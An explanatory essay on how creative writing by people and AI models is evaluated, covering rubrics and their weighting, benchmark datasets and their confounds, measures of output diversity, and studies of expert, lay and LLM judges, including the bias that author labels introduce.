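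However, those tasks included legal and financial documents as well as fiction, so the figures don't show how well the method works for stories alone. Criteria that a model derives from a prompt may also reward a dull story for doing what the prompt asked. And each prompt has its own criteria, so an 8 for a story written to one prompt may not mean the same as an 8 for a story written to another.

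Evaluators can also draw criteria from readers' comments. For *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) collected comments from a Reddit story-writing forum. They used a topic model, a program that finds words which tend to occur together, to sort the comments into ten groups, then named each group by hand. The groups cover a story's opening, middle and ending, its characters and scene description, and whether it is heartwarming, sad, scary, funny or novel.

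The experts' 14 tests do not cover whether a story is funny or frightening, and the Reddit list does not cover subtext. Chen and colleagues also let crowd workers choose the three to five aspects they felt most confident about for each story, so a comedy did not lose points for not being frightening. But the method depends on who comments, and few readers comment on a poor story, so the comments lean positive. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and comments and the forum's votes, and it gave fairy tales and children's books lower average scores than unpopular Reddit stories.

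### One word, several meanings

Two rubrics can use the same word for different qualities. In their survey, Yang and Jin call vague and inconsistent criteria a long-standing problem and merge definitions from many studies into a common list. On that list, fluency means that sentences are grammatical, free of typos and not repetitive. Neither Torrance nor Chakrabarty and colleagues use the word that way. Comparing two models' fluency scores from different studies could therefore be meaningless.

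Definitions of coherence differ more subtly. Yang and Jin define it as logical organisation and connection. One of the datasets Chen and colleagues used focuses on faults such as repeated plots and conflicting logic. The coherence test in the table above also requires the whole story to be engaging and satisfying. A clear, orderly account of a man's trip to the post office would do well on the first two definitions but could fail the third.

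Interest is also hard to define. The survey's merged definition covers enjoyment, entertainment and rich detail that engages the senses, so a gripping story with little detail might meet only part of it. Some datasets, including HANNA, rate surprise separately from interest. Judges then have to decide whether a good twist should raise one score or both. Two studies can therefore report different results for "interest" even if their judges have the same opinion of every story.

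### Halos and easy criteria

Even precise definitions don't guarantee that judges will score each criterion separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. He called this the halo effect. Similarly, a judge who loves a story's voice may also give its setting and ending higher scores.

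The 14 tests were open to this, because each expert read a story and then answered all the questions about it. Ten of the 14 pass rates for the professional stories lie between 89% and 94%. The stories may have been good in all ten ways, or experts may have kept answering yes because they recognised a masterly story. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought some overlap between the tests was very likely, but did not measure it.

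An evaluator can reduce the halo effect by having judges score every story on one criterion before moving to the next, or by giving each criterion to a different judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend that one expert answer all 14 questions, since totals are more reproducible than single answers. But the experts' totals would also agree if they simply shared an overall impression of each story. In that case, the magazine could have saved time by asking for one overall rating.

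Rubrics also tend to favour whatever judges can check easily. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, reuses only those of the 14 tests where expert agreement (kappa) was at least 0.4 and an LLM judge passed a further check. By the published figures, at most six tests meet the first condition. Each exclusion is sensible, because a score that judges can't reproduce is of little use, but the resulting measure of story quality leaves out coherence, character and pacing.

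Criteria that are easy to check often don't track what readers enjoy. Chen and colleagues tested an automatic metric built to detect incoherence in machine-written stories. Its scores correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings of coherence but at only 0.16 with their ratings of enjoyment.

Qualities that nobody has put into words are the hardest to include. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's shared preference written criteria can capture. They gathered records of real choices, such as votes, prizes and book deals, and had LLMs search for criteria that predicted those choices. They then compared a model that saw only scores on those criteria with one that could also learn from the texts. Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism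 and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a preference model put on the written criteria, the less it captured of the preferences those criteria leave out. This is direct evidence that written criteria can crowd out other preferences. It is weaker evidence that those other preferences can't be written down, since a perceptive critic might find words for what an LLM missed.

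### The case against adding up

Most rubrics end in a total. *QUIET* (2026) writes the usual assumption as a formula:

Quality = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is the score on one criterion and each *w* is its weight. In the 14 tests, every weight is 1 and every score is 0 or 1. The formula has no term for how criteria affect each other, so an original form adds one point whether it strengthens the characters or leaves no room for them. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that such effects are everywhere in fiction, because a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, which in turn limits the tone. It also reports that a detailed tree of criteria built for the same project failed for this reason.

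Suppose the magazine applies the 14 tests to two new stories. In *The Clock*, two brothers clear their late mother's house, quarrel over a clock and make up. The story is competent throughout but forgettable. It passes 12 tests, failing only those for original theme and original form.

*Questions for the Witness* consists entirely of a barrister's questions in court. A reader slowly realises that the barrister is questioning her own sister about a drowning, and that she has started asking about things only someone who was there could know. The editor can't stop thinking about it. The story fails the tests for scene and exposition, ending, perspective, emotion, setting and character, because it has no scenes, no second voice and no visible courtroom, and it breaks off in the middle of a question. It passes the other eight tests and loses by 12 to 8.

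Nearly all of its six failures follow from one bold choice, to leave out the answers, but the total counts each failure as a separate mistake. The same choice also produces the subtext and the original form, which earn two points between them.

The magazine could give more weight to original theme and original form, the only two tests that the courtroom story passes and *The Clock* fails. Each would need more than three times the weight of any other test for the courtroom story to win. Or the magazine could replace yes/no answers with a scale from 1 to 5. If *The Clock* gets a 3 on every test it passed, the courtroom story gets a 5 on every test it passed, and every failure gets a 1, the courtroom story wins by 46 to 38.

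The magazine could instead excuse failures that a story's form makes unavoidable. If it ignores scene, perspective, emotion and setting for the courtroom story, the story passes eight of ten tests, or 80%, which is still below the 86% for *The Clock*. If it ignores character too, the figure rises to 89% and the courtroom story wins. But the editor's choice of which failures to excuse then decides the winner, so the result is effectively a holistic judgement.

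Equal weights are often accidental too. Fluency has five tests and originality three, so fluency makes up 36% of the total and originality 21%, only because the experts' suggestions happened to group that way. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts. Their ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.58 with originality, but only 0.29 with fluency and 0.25 with elaboration. Many of the texts were a single sentence, and correlations are not weights, but the figures don't support counting the three equally.

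### The case for adding up, and for rubrics

Simple addition has a better record than these examples suggest. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights often predicted outcomes, such as graduate students' performance, better than experts' overall judgement. Experts are good at choosing what to look at but combine it inconsistently. Dawes could check his totals against later outcomes, but a story has no later outcome that everyone accepts as the measure of its quality.

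Totals are safest when the gaps are wide and there are many stories. The experts who applied the 14 tests also ranked each group of four stories by preference, and they put the *New Yorker* story, which had the higher total, first 89% of the time. A company comparing two models over a thousand stories can tolerate misjudging a few strange ones, but a prize jury may be looking for one of those strange stories.

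The individual answers to a rubric can be useful even without a total score. GPT-4 and Claude had nearly equal overall pass rates, but GPT-4 did better on the cliché test (44% to 19%) and Claude did better on endings (33% to 19%). The experts' written reasons are even more useful, because they can include the kind of feedback a writing teacher might give a student. Several said that the models didn't know how to end a story, and one explained that the endings grew in scope until they were about legacy and community instead of the characters.

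A rubric is also much easier to teach than an editor's instinct for a good ending. None of the ten experts who applied the tests had helped write them, yet they reached moderate agreement using only the questions and explanations.

People can also dispute a rubric. A bare score of 6 out of 10 gives an author nothing to answer, but if she is told that her ending isn't earned, she can point to the sentence on the first page that prepares for it, or object to the criterion itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their tests reflect a small panel with a background in Western "highbrow" fiction. They warn that the tests may undervalue a story that keeps to one viewpoint, a traditional myth told in its traditional form, or an ending that deliberately withholds closure, as in Brecht's plays. A jury that relied on unspoken taste might have all the same biases, but an author would find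 them much harder to demonstrate.

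## Choosing the prompts and texts

Judges can only compare the stories they are given, however good their rubric is. To build a dataset, researchers choose prompts, collect texts that answer them, and label the better text in each pair. They also look for confounds, which are differences unrelated to quality, such as length, that could explain the labels.

### LitBench: votes on Reddit

LitBench takes its stories and votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. If the prompts differed, the votes might only reflect which subject more people want to read about.

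Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and those that were very short or very long. They then paired stories whose upvotes differed by at least a quarter of the winner's total. Some narrow wins still qualify, such as 14 votes to 10, which is recorded in the dataset the same way as 4,000 to 10.

Posting time is a confound because early stories have longer to collect votes. If a story from nine in the morning has 400 votes and one from three in the afternoon has 300, the first may be better or just earlier. LitBench therefore keeps a pair only if the later story got more votes. As a result, the writer of every winning story could have read the losing one first. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing only stories that appeared within 15 minutes of each other.

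To correct for length, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length between the two stories, then balanced the pairs in which the longer story won against those in which the shorter one won. This left 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 training pairs. The test stories average 550 words and date from 2023 or later, and the training stories are older.

The researchers checked these corrections by training the same small model on less carefully cleaned data. When it was trained on 395,000 pairs not corrected for posting time, its accuracy on the test pairs never rose much above 65%. With 1.03 million pairs corrected for time but not length, accuracy levelled off at 70% and the model usually chose the longer story. The 43,827 cleaned pairs gave better results than either. The test somewhat favours the cleaned data because the test pairs were cleaned in the same way,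 but it also shows that far more data did not make up for a confound.

A LitBench label records popularity with one community, Reddit's users. Fein and colleagues cite reports that these users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and note that people also upvote for social reasons. In the 50 pairs they read themselves, the winners often had a twist or a good joke, as in a story about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losers were dry or confusing. The widow's list in *Salt Register* would probably do badly with these voters.

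### WritingPreferenceBench: trained evaluators

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses, all written by AI models. Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 genres, an LLM expanded the outlines into full prompts, and the instructors reviewed them. Twenty models then wrote five responses to each prompt. The genres include poetry and fairy tales but also product manuals and meeting minutes, so an overall score covers much that few people would call creative writing.

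Ying and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical mistakes, factual errors or clear violations of the prompt. They did this because a machine can pick the better text in many pairs just by spotting errors, and they wanted to know whether machines could recognise creativity and style.

Eleven evaluators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work fit to publish, and a 2 meant competent but predictable work. A pair stayed in the dataset only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

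These labels record a trained preference. The evaluators spent eight hours in training, scoring 50 examples with agreed answers and discussing where they had differed. This probably made them more consistent, partly by teaching them the trainers' taste. Their guide lists the word "quantum" in a non-scientific context as an example of flawed word choice, which is useful advice about chatbot prose but a strange rule for literature. Dropping the pairs that divided the evaluators also removes many of the cases where good readers disagree.

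Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but in their own figures the English winners average 1,450 words and the losers 840. Some very long winners explain much of that gap, though the medians also differ, at 962 and 792. The researchers see the wider range of lengths among winners as a sign of creativity. It could equally mean that evaluators liked longer texts, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

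### The Writing Quality benchmark: five sources of labels

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark. The benchmark has 4,729 judgements but 3,344 distinct pairs, because four of the datasets count each pair twice, once in each order. This helps to expose judges that favour whichever text comes first.

| Source | Distinct pairs | Texts compared | Who chose the better one? |
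|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 72 | The *New Yorker* stories and AI versions from the 14 tests | Three experts |
| LAMP test set | 603 | AI-written paragraphs before and after editing | Three professional writers |
| Style Mimic | 150 | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and imitations by writing students | Nobody: the famous author wins by assumption |
| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and AI versions | Nobody: the famous author wins by assumption |
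| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two chatbots' responses to a user's request | Members of the public |

For 710 of these pairs, then, the label records the author's reputation. Reputation is usually a reasonable guide to quality, but a student could write a better paragraph than one of Joan Didion's weaker ones. Synthetic Mirror has a further confound, because a person wrote every winner and a machine wrote every loser. Pangram, which detects AI text and doesn't assess quality, identified all the winners.

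The public votes also needed cleaning. Chakrabarty and colleagues began with 100,000 LM Arena conversations in the creative writing category. Filtering by language and length and removing ties left 7,981, but many of those were not strictly creative writing. The researchers then used an LLM to filter the set down to 1,959.

The researchers trained their own scoring models mostly on a different kind of label, editors' corrections. The LAMP collection has 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers edited, and the training method assumes that each edited version is better than the draft. One paragraph describes a driver waiting out a storm. Among other changes, the editor cut a remark that the rain seemed to match the narrator's heartbeat, and the paragraph's quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10.

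Corrections are unusually informative labels. The original and edited versions describe the same events in mostly the same words, so topic can't explain the preference, and anyone can see exactly what the editor changed. However, an editor polishing a few hundred words can delete a cliché more easily than replace a dull idea, so a model that learns from these pairs will learn more about sentences than about plots.

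### Texts a model already knows

A model that has seen a story in training may also have seen what people thought of the story. An LLM that judges a passage by Haruki Murakami may recognise it and favour it for its reputation. But recognising a passage doesn't guarantee that the model will prefer it. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example of an LLM that preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

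Memorised stories can also distort a test of writing, since a model that reproduces a little-known story from memory may get credit for inventing it. Fein and colleagues chose recent stories for their test set partly because the models they studied were less likely to have been trained on them. This protection is temporary, because developers can train later models on the same stories. Unpublished stories are safer, but publishing the dataset exposes them to the same problem.

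### Prompts that do some of the writing

Some prompts specify so much of the story that a writer can do well mainly by following instructions. One prompt in WritingPreferenceBench is for a story about a young person whose new upstairs neighbour makes a strange, rhythmic noise at night. The protagonist must confront the neighbour and discover an "unexpected and poignant truth", and the story should deal with alienation, misunderstanding and eventual reconciliation. A writer who makes the truth funny, or leaves the neighbours as enemies, has not followed the prompt, even if the story is excellent.

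The evaluators' general criteria included how well each text satisfied its prompt. That makes sense for a wedding speech, which has a practical purpose, but less sense for measuring literary quality. An evaluator can separate prompt adherence from quality by first checking whether each story meets a few essential requirements, then comparing only those that do. Loose prompts also help, such as the magazine's "something borrowed", which one writer answered with a story about a ladder and another with one about an umbrella and a missing Tuesday.

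Detailed prompts also supply ideas that the writer would otherwise have to invent. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked LLMs to write paragraphs from 50 prompts, each in a short version averaging 30 words and a long version averaging 180. The long version was often more than half the length of the paragraph it asked for. The researchers' scoring model gave the LLMs median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10 with the short prompts, while the newest LLMs scored about 7 with the long ones. Writing students who worked from the long prompts scored 8.6. The students' lead is less reliable than the gain from longer prompts, because the researchers had trained the scoring model on examples of published writing that they had given high marks.

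### Excerpts and whole works

Most of these texts are short because reading takes time. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read two average LitBench stories in under five minutes, but needs more than ten hours to read two 80,000-word novels. A researcher who wants thousands of comparisons can't easily pay for that much reading.

An excerpt can show whether someone writes good sentences and handles a scene well. Readers can tell from the opening of *Night Ferry* whether the discovery of the chained lifeboats is tense, but not whether the explanation is worth waiting 300 pages for. They also can't judge from a short text whether a character changes convincingly over many years or whether a subplot adds enough to justify including it. Repetition is harder to notice too, since a mannerism that is charming in a 300-word story may be unbearable the fiftieth time it appears in a novel.

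*WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) came closer to testing novel writing. It took ten consecutive chapters from each of 4,000 popular Chinese web novels. An LLM summarised each chapter's characters, main events and important scenes, and the models under test wrote chapters from those summaries. The main test used 100 of the novels, or 1,000 chapters.

The test has far more chapters than the 96 in EQ-Bench's long-form benchmark, but the models work from summaries, so they skip the most difficult part of writing a novel, which is inventing the plot, deciding what to reveal when, and finding an ending. An LLM judge placed ten of the 24 models above the 96th percentile of the human novels. This is evidence that those ten could write a chapter from someone else's plan, but much weaker evidence that they could write a novel.

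### When the unit is a set of stories

Every method so far would give full marks to a model that wrote the same excellent story a thousand times. Suppose the magazine asks two models for ten stories each about something borrowed. One returns ten versions of "The Ladder", with new names and different tools, and each scores 8 out of 10. The other returns ten different stories that average 7. The first model has the higher average, but an editor could print only one of its stories.

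How much it matters that a model tells many people the same story depends on who is affected. A parent who wants one bedtime story loses nothing if a thousand other families get the same one, and some of the ChatGPT users in Gupta and colleagues' data wanted nearly the same scene again and again. The repetition can do more harm to a magazine, or to a culture in which millions of people write with the same few models.

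*CreativityPrism* usefully distinguishes novelty, how far one text departs from ordinary answers, from diversity, how much a model's answers differ from one another. A model could have one without the other, by writing the same very strange story every time or by writing a wide range of conventional ones.

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern blames benchmarks for the sameness of AI writing. Because benchmarks score each sample separately, they never penalise mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. They also reward whatever the average voter likes, so developers who want higher scores have little reason to fix the problem. Gwern thinks developers could fix it if they cared. He points out that the AI music company Suno improved its monotonous lyrics once it decided they were a problem.

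Gwern proposes about two dozen tests, most of which compare texts with one another. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on until it repeats itself. Models that last more rounds score better. In another, models write shaggy-dog stories, which are meant to have no point, and other models try to state the moral. If they all find the same moral, the model that wrote the story has failed. Gwern wants these tests to run without human judges, whom he considers slow, expensive and increasingly likely to use AI themselves. However, an automated test may score incoherent writing as varied.

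*NoveltyBench* also accounts for quality. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers. Some of the prompts are creative, such as a request for a riddle, and others are not, such as a request for a capital city in Africa. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 models and used a trained classifier to group answers that were effectively the same. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new names counted as a repeat. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

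GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist or Silvermist in three of five attempts. The researchers' own suggestions included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg.

Smaller models gave more varied answers, with Llama 3.2 1B averaging 6.74, but variety is worth little if the answers are bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated a combined score:

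Utility = (n₁u₁ + 0.8n₂u₂ + 0.64n₃u₃ + ...) ÷ (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...)

Each *u* is an answer's quality out of 10, and each *n* is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat. The weights shrink because the formula assumes an 80% chance that a user who has seen one answer will ask for another. If a model writes three different stories that score 8, 8 and 6, its utility is about 7.5. If the second repeats the first, utility falls to about 4.9. On this measure, GPT-4o scored 3.27 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81.

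Those models are now old, but studies of newer ones also find a lot of sameness. It is hard to decide how much is normal, because any two stories about a borrowed ladder will have something in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. More generally, it compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts.

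*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy to pass. Two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In the paper's tests, 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used. That explains only part of the original result, since the original study's pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found many minor metaphors in place of the second cluster, though 80.5% of the answers from their 15 models still compared time to a river.

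*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) uses a stricter comparison for fiction. The study analysed 51,240 stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 213 features such as who narrates and how the conflict ends. Stories by different models from the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories from different prompts on similar subjects. Two people who shared a prompt would presumably write more similar stories than two who didn't, but the study has no pairs of human stories, so it can't show whether 41% is unusual.

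Thennal D K and Hatzel took human stories of 200 to 300 words from Reddit and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write two stories for each of the same 44 prompts. An automatic method then compared one story with two others and chose the closer match. It agreed with human readers 82% of the time. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the first story, the method chose it in 80–90% of cases for most of the larger models. When the first story and one candidate were both by people, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. It more often judged the model's story to be closer, as if the models were writing an average of what people write.

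It is less clear how easily users can get more variety. Zhang and colleagues found that three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight people when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much more like each other than like human ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since it is easy to find a new name for a horse, but a new story can have different characters and a different setting and still have the same plot.

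## Choosing the judges

Psychologists who study creativity usually use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it the most common way to evaluate creativity. The technique has no rubric and rests on Amabile's proposal that a piece of work is creative to the extent that suitable observers, judging independently, agree that it is.

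### Agreement as the evidence

A researcher using the technique gives everyone the same open-ended task, such as writing a short poem in a set form. She then recruits judges who know the field, so poets judge poems and fiction writers judge stories. Each judge reads all the entries alone, in a different random order, and rates them against one another rather than against the best poems ever written. She doesn't define creativity for the judges, train them or let them confer. They also rate a few other qualities, such as technical skill, so that she can check whether their creativity ratings reflect more than how well made the entries are. She averages the ratings if the judges agree closely enough, but otherwise the ratings can't serve as a measurement.

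The ban on training matters because the judges' agreement is supposed to be evidence about the work they judge. The evaluators for WritingPreferenceBench had learned to score alike, so their agreement partly shows that the training worked. When ten poets who have never discussed creativity pick out the same poems, the explanation must lie in the poems or in the poets' shared background.

Amabile used the technique to study motivation. In a 1985 experiment, 72 writers each wrote two short poems. Between the two poems, some ranked reasons for writing related to money or reputation, and others ranked reasons related to enjoying the work. A panel of poets, who didn't know about the groups, rated the second poems of the money-and-reputation group as less creative. The experiment needed judges who could tell more creative poems from less creative ones, but it didn't need a theory of what makes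 a poem creative.

Panels of five to ten experts typically reach reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 means that another such panel would rank the work identically. That is high for a subjective judgement, but scores are only comparable within one batch. A poem rated 5 among schoolchildren's poems might be rated 2 among published ones. The technique also can't show that the experts are right, because its only standard is their agreement, and a panel of poets in 1900 would probably have agreed on different poems.

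### Poets, students and crowd workers

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers have often used students instead. James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues tested this substitution in 2008 with 205 poems, which ten poets and 106 college students rated for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, so the students' ratings barely predicted the poets'.

The students' average rating had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but only because there were so many students and averaging cancels out individual quirks. The average of ten students would have had a reliability of about 0.6. A large enough crowd can therefore produce a very stable score that experts would reject.

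Stories gave a different result. In 2009, Kaufman, Baer and Jason Cole compared expert and novice ratings of short fiction and found that the two groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.71. One plausible reason is that nearly everyone has read, heard and watched thousands of stories, while few people read poetry after leaving school. So the case for using expert judges may be stronger for *Salt Register*, the widow's prose poem, than for a thriller like *Night Ferry*.

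AI researchers mostly hired crowd workers. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer reviewed 45 papers on open-ended text generation and found that most left out important details about the workers and the task. They then had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and a group of English teachers rate stories by people and by GPT-2, a model whose writing often became incoherent within a paragraph. The teachers rated the human stories higher, but the workers rated both kinds about the same, even after strict screening. The workers were better at telling them apart when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side.

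The workers missed obvious faults in these stories, probably because they were reading fast. The stories were too weak for a difference in taste to explain the workers' judgments. Current models seldom make such obvious mistakes, so carelessness is now a much less convincing explanation when lay readers prefer an AI story.

### Readers who prefer the AI story

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, psychologists at Villanova University, had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories for *Bot or not* (2026). People wrote three of the stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and sometimes this was false.

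Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by about 3%. Readers therefore most liked AI stories labeled as human-written. An earlier version of the paper, with 1,498 participants, reported the same two effects.

In a second experiment, about 900 people guessed who had written various texts. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, no better than a coin toss. People who knew AI systems well guessed more accurately, while those who said they had a literary background were less accurate.

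The number of readers makes the preference for AI stories look firmer than it is. With 1,682 people, chance differences between readers hardly matter, but they all judged the same six stories. If one of the three human stories happened to be dull, the average rating for human stories would fall however many people read it. Adding another thirty stories would make the result depend less on any single one.

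*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) has the same problem on a smaller scale. Twenty volunteers at a public library in northern Italy read a story by Alberto Moravia and two ChatGPT imitations, without knowing that AI was involved. Eighteen rated all three. Moravia's story averaged 6.83 out of 10 and the imitations 7.33 and 7.42, but individual scores varied by around two points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

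In their comments, some readers said the AI stories reminded them of Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino, but the real Italian classic reminded one reader of Nick Hornby. None of the readers mentioned the grammatical errors and English-sounding phrases that translators and translation students had noticed in the same texts. Farrell points out that the translators had been looking for signs of AI, while the library readers only had to say how much they liked each story.

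Ismayilzada and colleagues compared experts and lay readers on a much larger set of stories. Sixty people and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. Lay readers and three LLM judges rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones, but the two expert readers did not. Longer and more complicated language seemed to raise the lay readers' and LLMs' ratings, whereas the experts responded more to the ideas.

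These "experts" were psychology graduate students with some creative writing experience, well short of Amabile's requirement. Each expert scored all 431 stories, while the 96 lay readers scored about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. A reader may find the phrase atmospheric in one story but will notice the repetition by the twentieth. Part of the gap between experts and lay readers may therefore come from how many AI stories the experts had just read, and a lay reader who read all 431 might agree with them.

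### When experts change their minds

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, of Stony Brook, Columbia and Michigan, found the sharpest split. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* uses the same design as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment. Its 159 readers, 28 of them experts, compared passages of up to 450 words.

The researchers report odds ratios, where 1 means that AI and human passages were equally likely to win and anything below 1 means that the human passages won more often. When the models had only a prompt and some examples, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for closeness to the author's style. Lay readers' preferences were mixed, and many preferred the AI prose.

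After the AI received further training on each author's books, the experts' ratios rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. The experts now judged the AI much better than the human writers at imitating an author's style, but only slightly better in quality. A news story that says experts "preferred the AI" could refer to either result.

In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said that experts had disliked over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and smoothness that felt unearned. Further training removed many of these quirks, but some authors were harder to copy than others. Tony Tulathimutte was difficult partly because he has published fewer books and partly because his jokes and sudden shifts of tone came out bland. Dhillon added that some lay readers might still have rated those passages highly, because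 good prose and a particular author's voice are different things.

The experts mostly stopped objecting to machine writing when certain habits disappeared from it, which suggests that they objected to those habits rather than to machine writing itself. But readers can also recognise a passage as AI-written by those habits, and may mark it down because an AI wrote it as well as for its style.

### What an author label does

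Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in 99 styles. A man has an argument on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 of these versions in English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a telling in Cockney. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each style, then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version matched the style better.

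One group of judges saw no author labels, a second saw accurate labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | Accurate labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models favoured whichever text had the human label, and each did so more strongly than people did on average. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's imitations, and the effect was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin also report that judges praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other.

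Queneau is a famous writer, so some judges may have been deferring to him rather than to human authors in general. Haverals and Martin tested this on models by using the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and by describing the AI as award-winning. The effect stayed about the same size. They didn't run these tests on people, so Queneau's reputation may still explain some of the 13.7 points among human judges.

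They suggest that models learned the bias from human writing about AI. A model might also treat a label as a hint about which answer the questioner expects. Either way, researchers need to hide the author from an LLM judge as carefully as from a person, which includes removing anything like "GPT-4 output" from the prompt.

Many other experiments have found that people mark down writing labeled as AI-generated. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 of these experiments, with 27,491 participants. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes readers who rated stories poorly when told that AI had written them, even when a person had.

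The effect of an AI label also depends on the genre and on what the researchers measure. In two experiments with 325 and 489 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that the label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people part of a story under a human or an AI label and asked how much money and time they would give up to finish it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but not what they would give up to read the rest. Some people may rate AI writing lower because they feel they should, even though they want to know what happens next.

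### Missed faults or trained taste

Experts and lay readers may disagree because experts notice faults that others miss. The library readers overlooked grammatical errors that the translators had seen. Such errors are not a matter of taste, and neither are inconsistencies, such as a character falling out of a chair that was never in the room. On this view, lay readers would agree with the experts if they read more slowly or if somebody showed them the fault, just as the discovery of the key in the barrel proved Hume's wine tasters right.

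Experts may also share a taste they learned in training. Creative writing programmes teach students to distrust familiar metaphors and passages that explain what a character feels, and graduates then teach, edit and sit on juries. Yet a reader can enjoy being told exactly how the heroine feels without having missed anything in the story. If everyone on a panel learned the same rules, they would mostly agree whether or not the rules made stories better.

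An evaluator can partly separate the two by pointing out the supposed fault and asking the reader to judge again. The novelist Lincoln Michel in effect did this when he criticised an AI story because its images made no sense. Some readers, he recalls in *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* (Michel, 2026), agreed that the metaphors were mixed and the sentences unintelligible, but said they didn't care. They liked the story despite these faults, so more careful reading would not have brought them closer to Michel's view.

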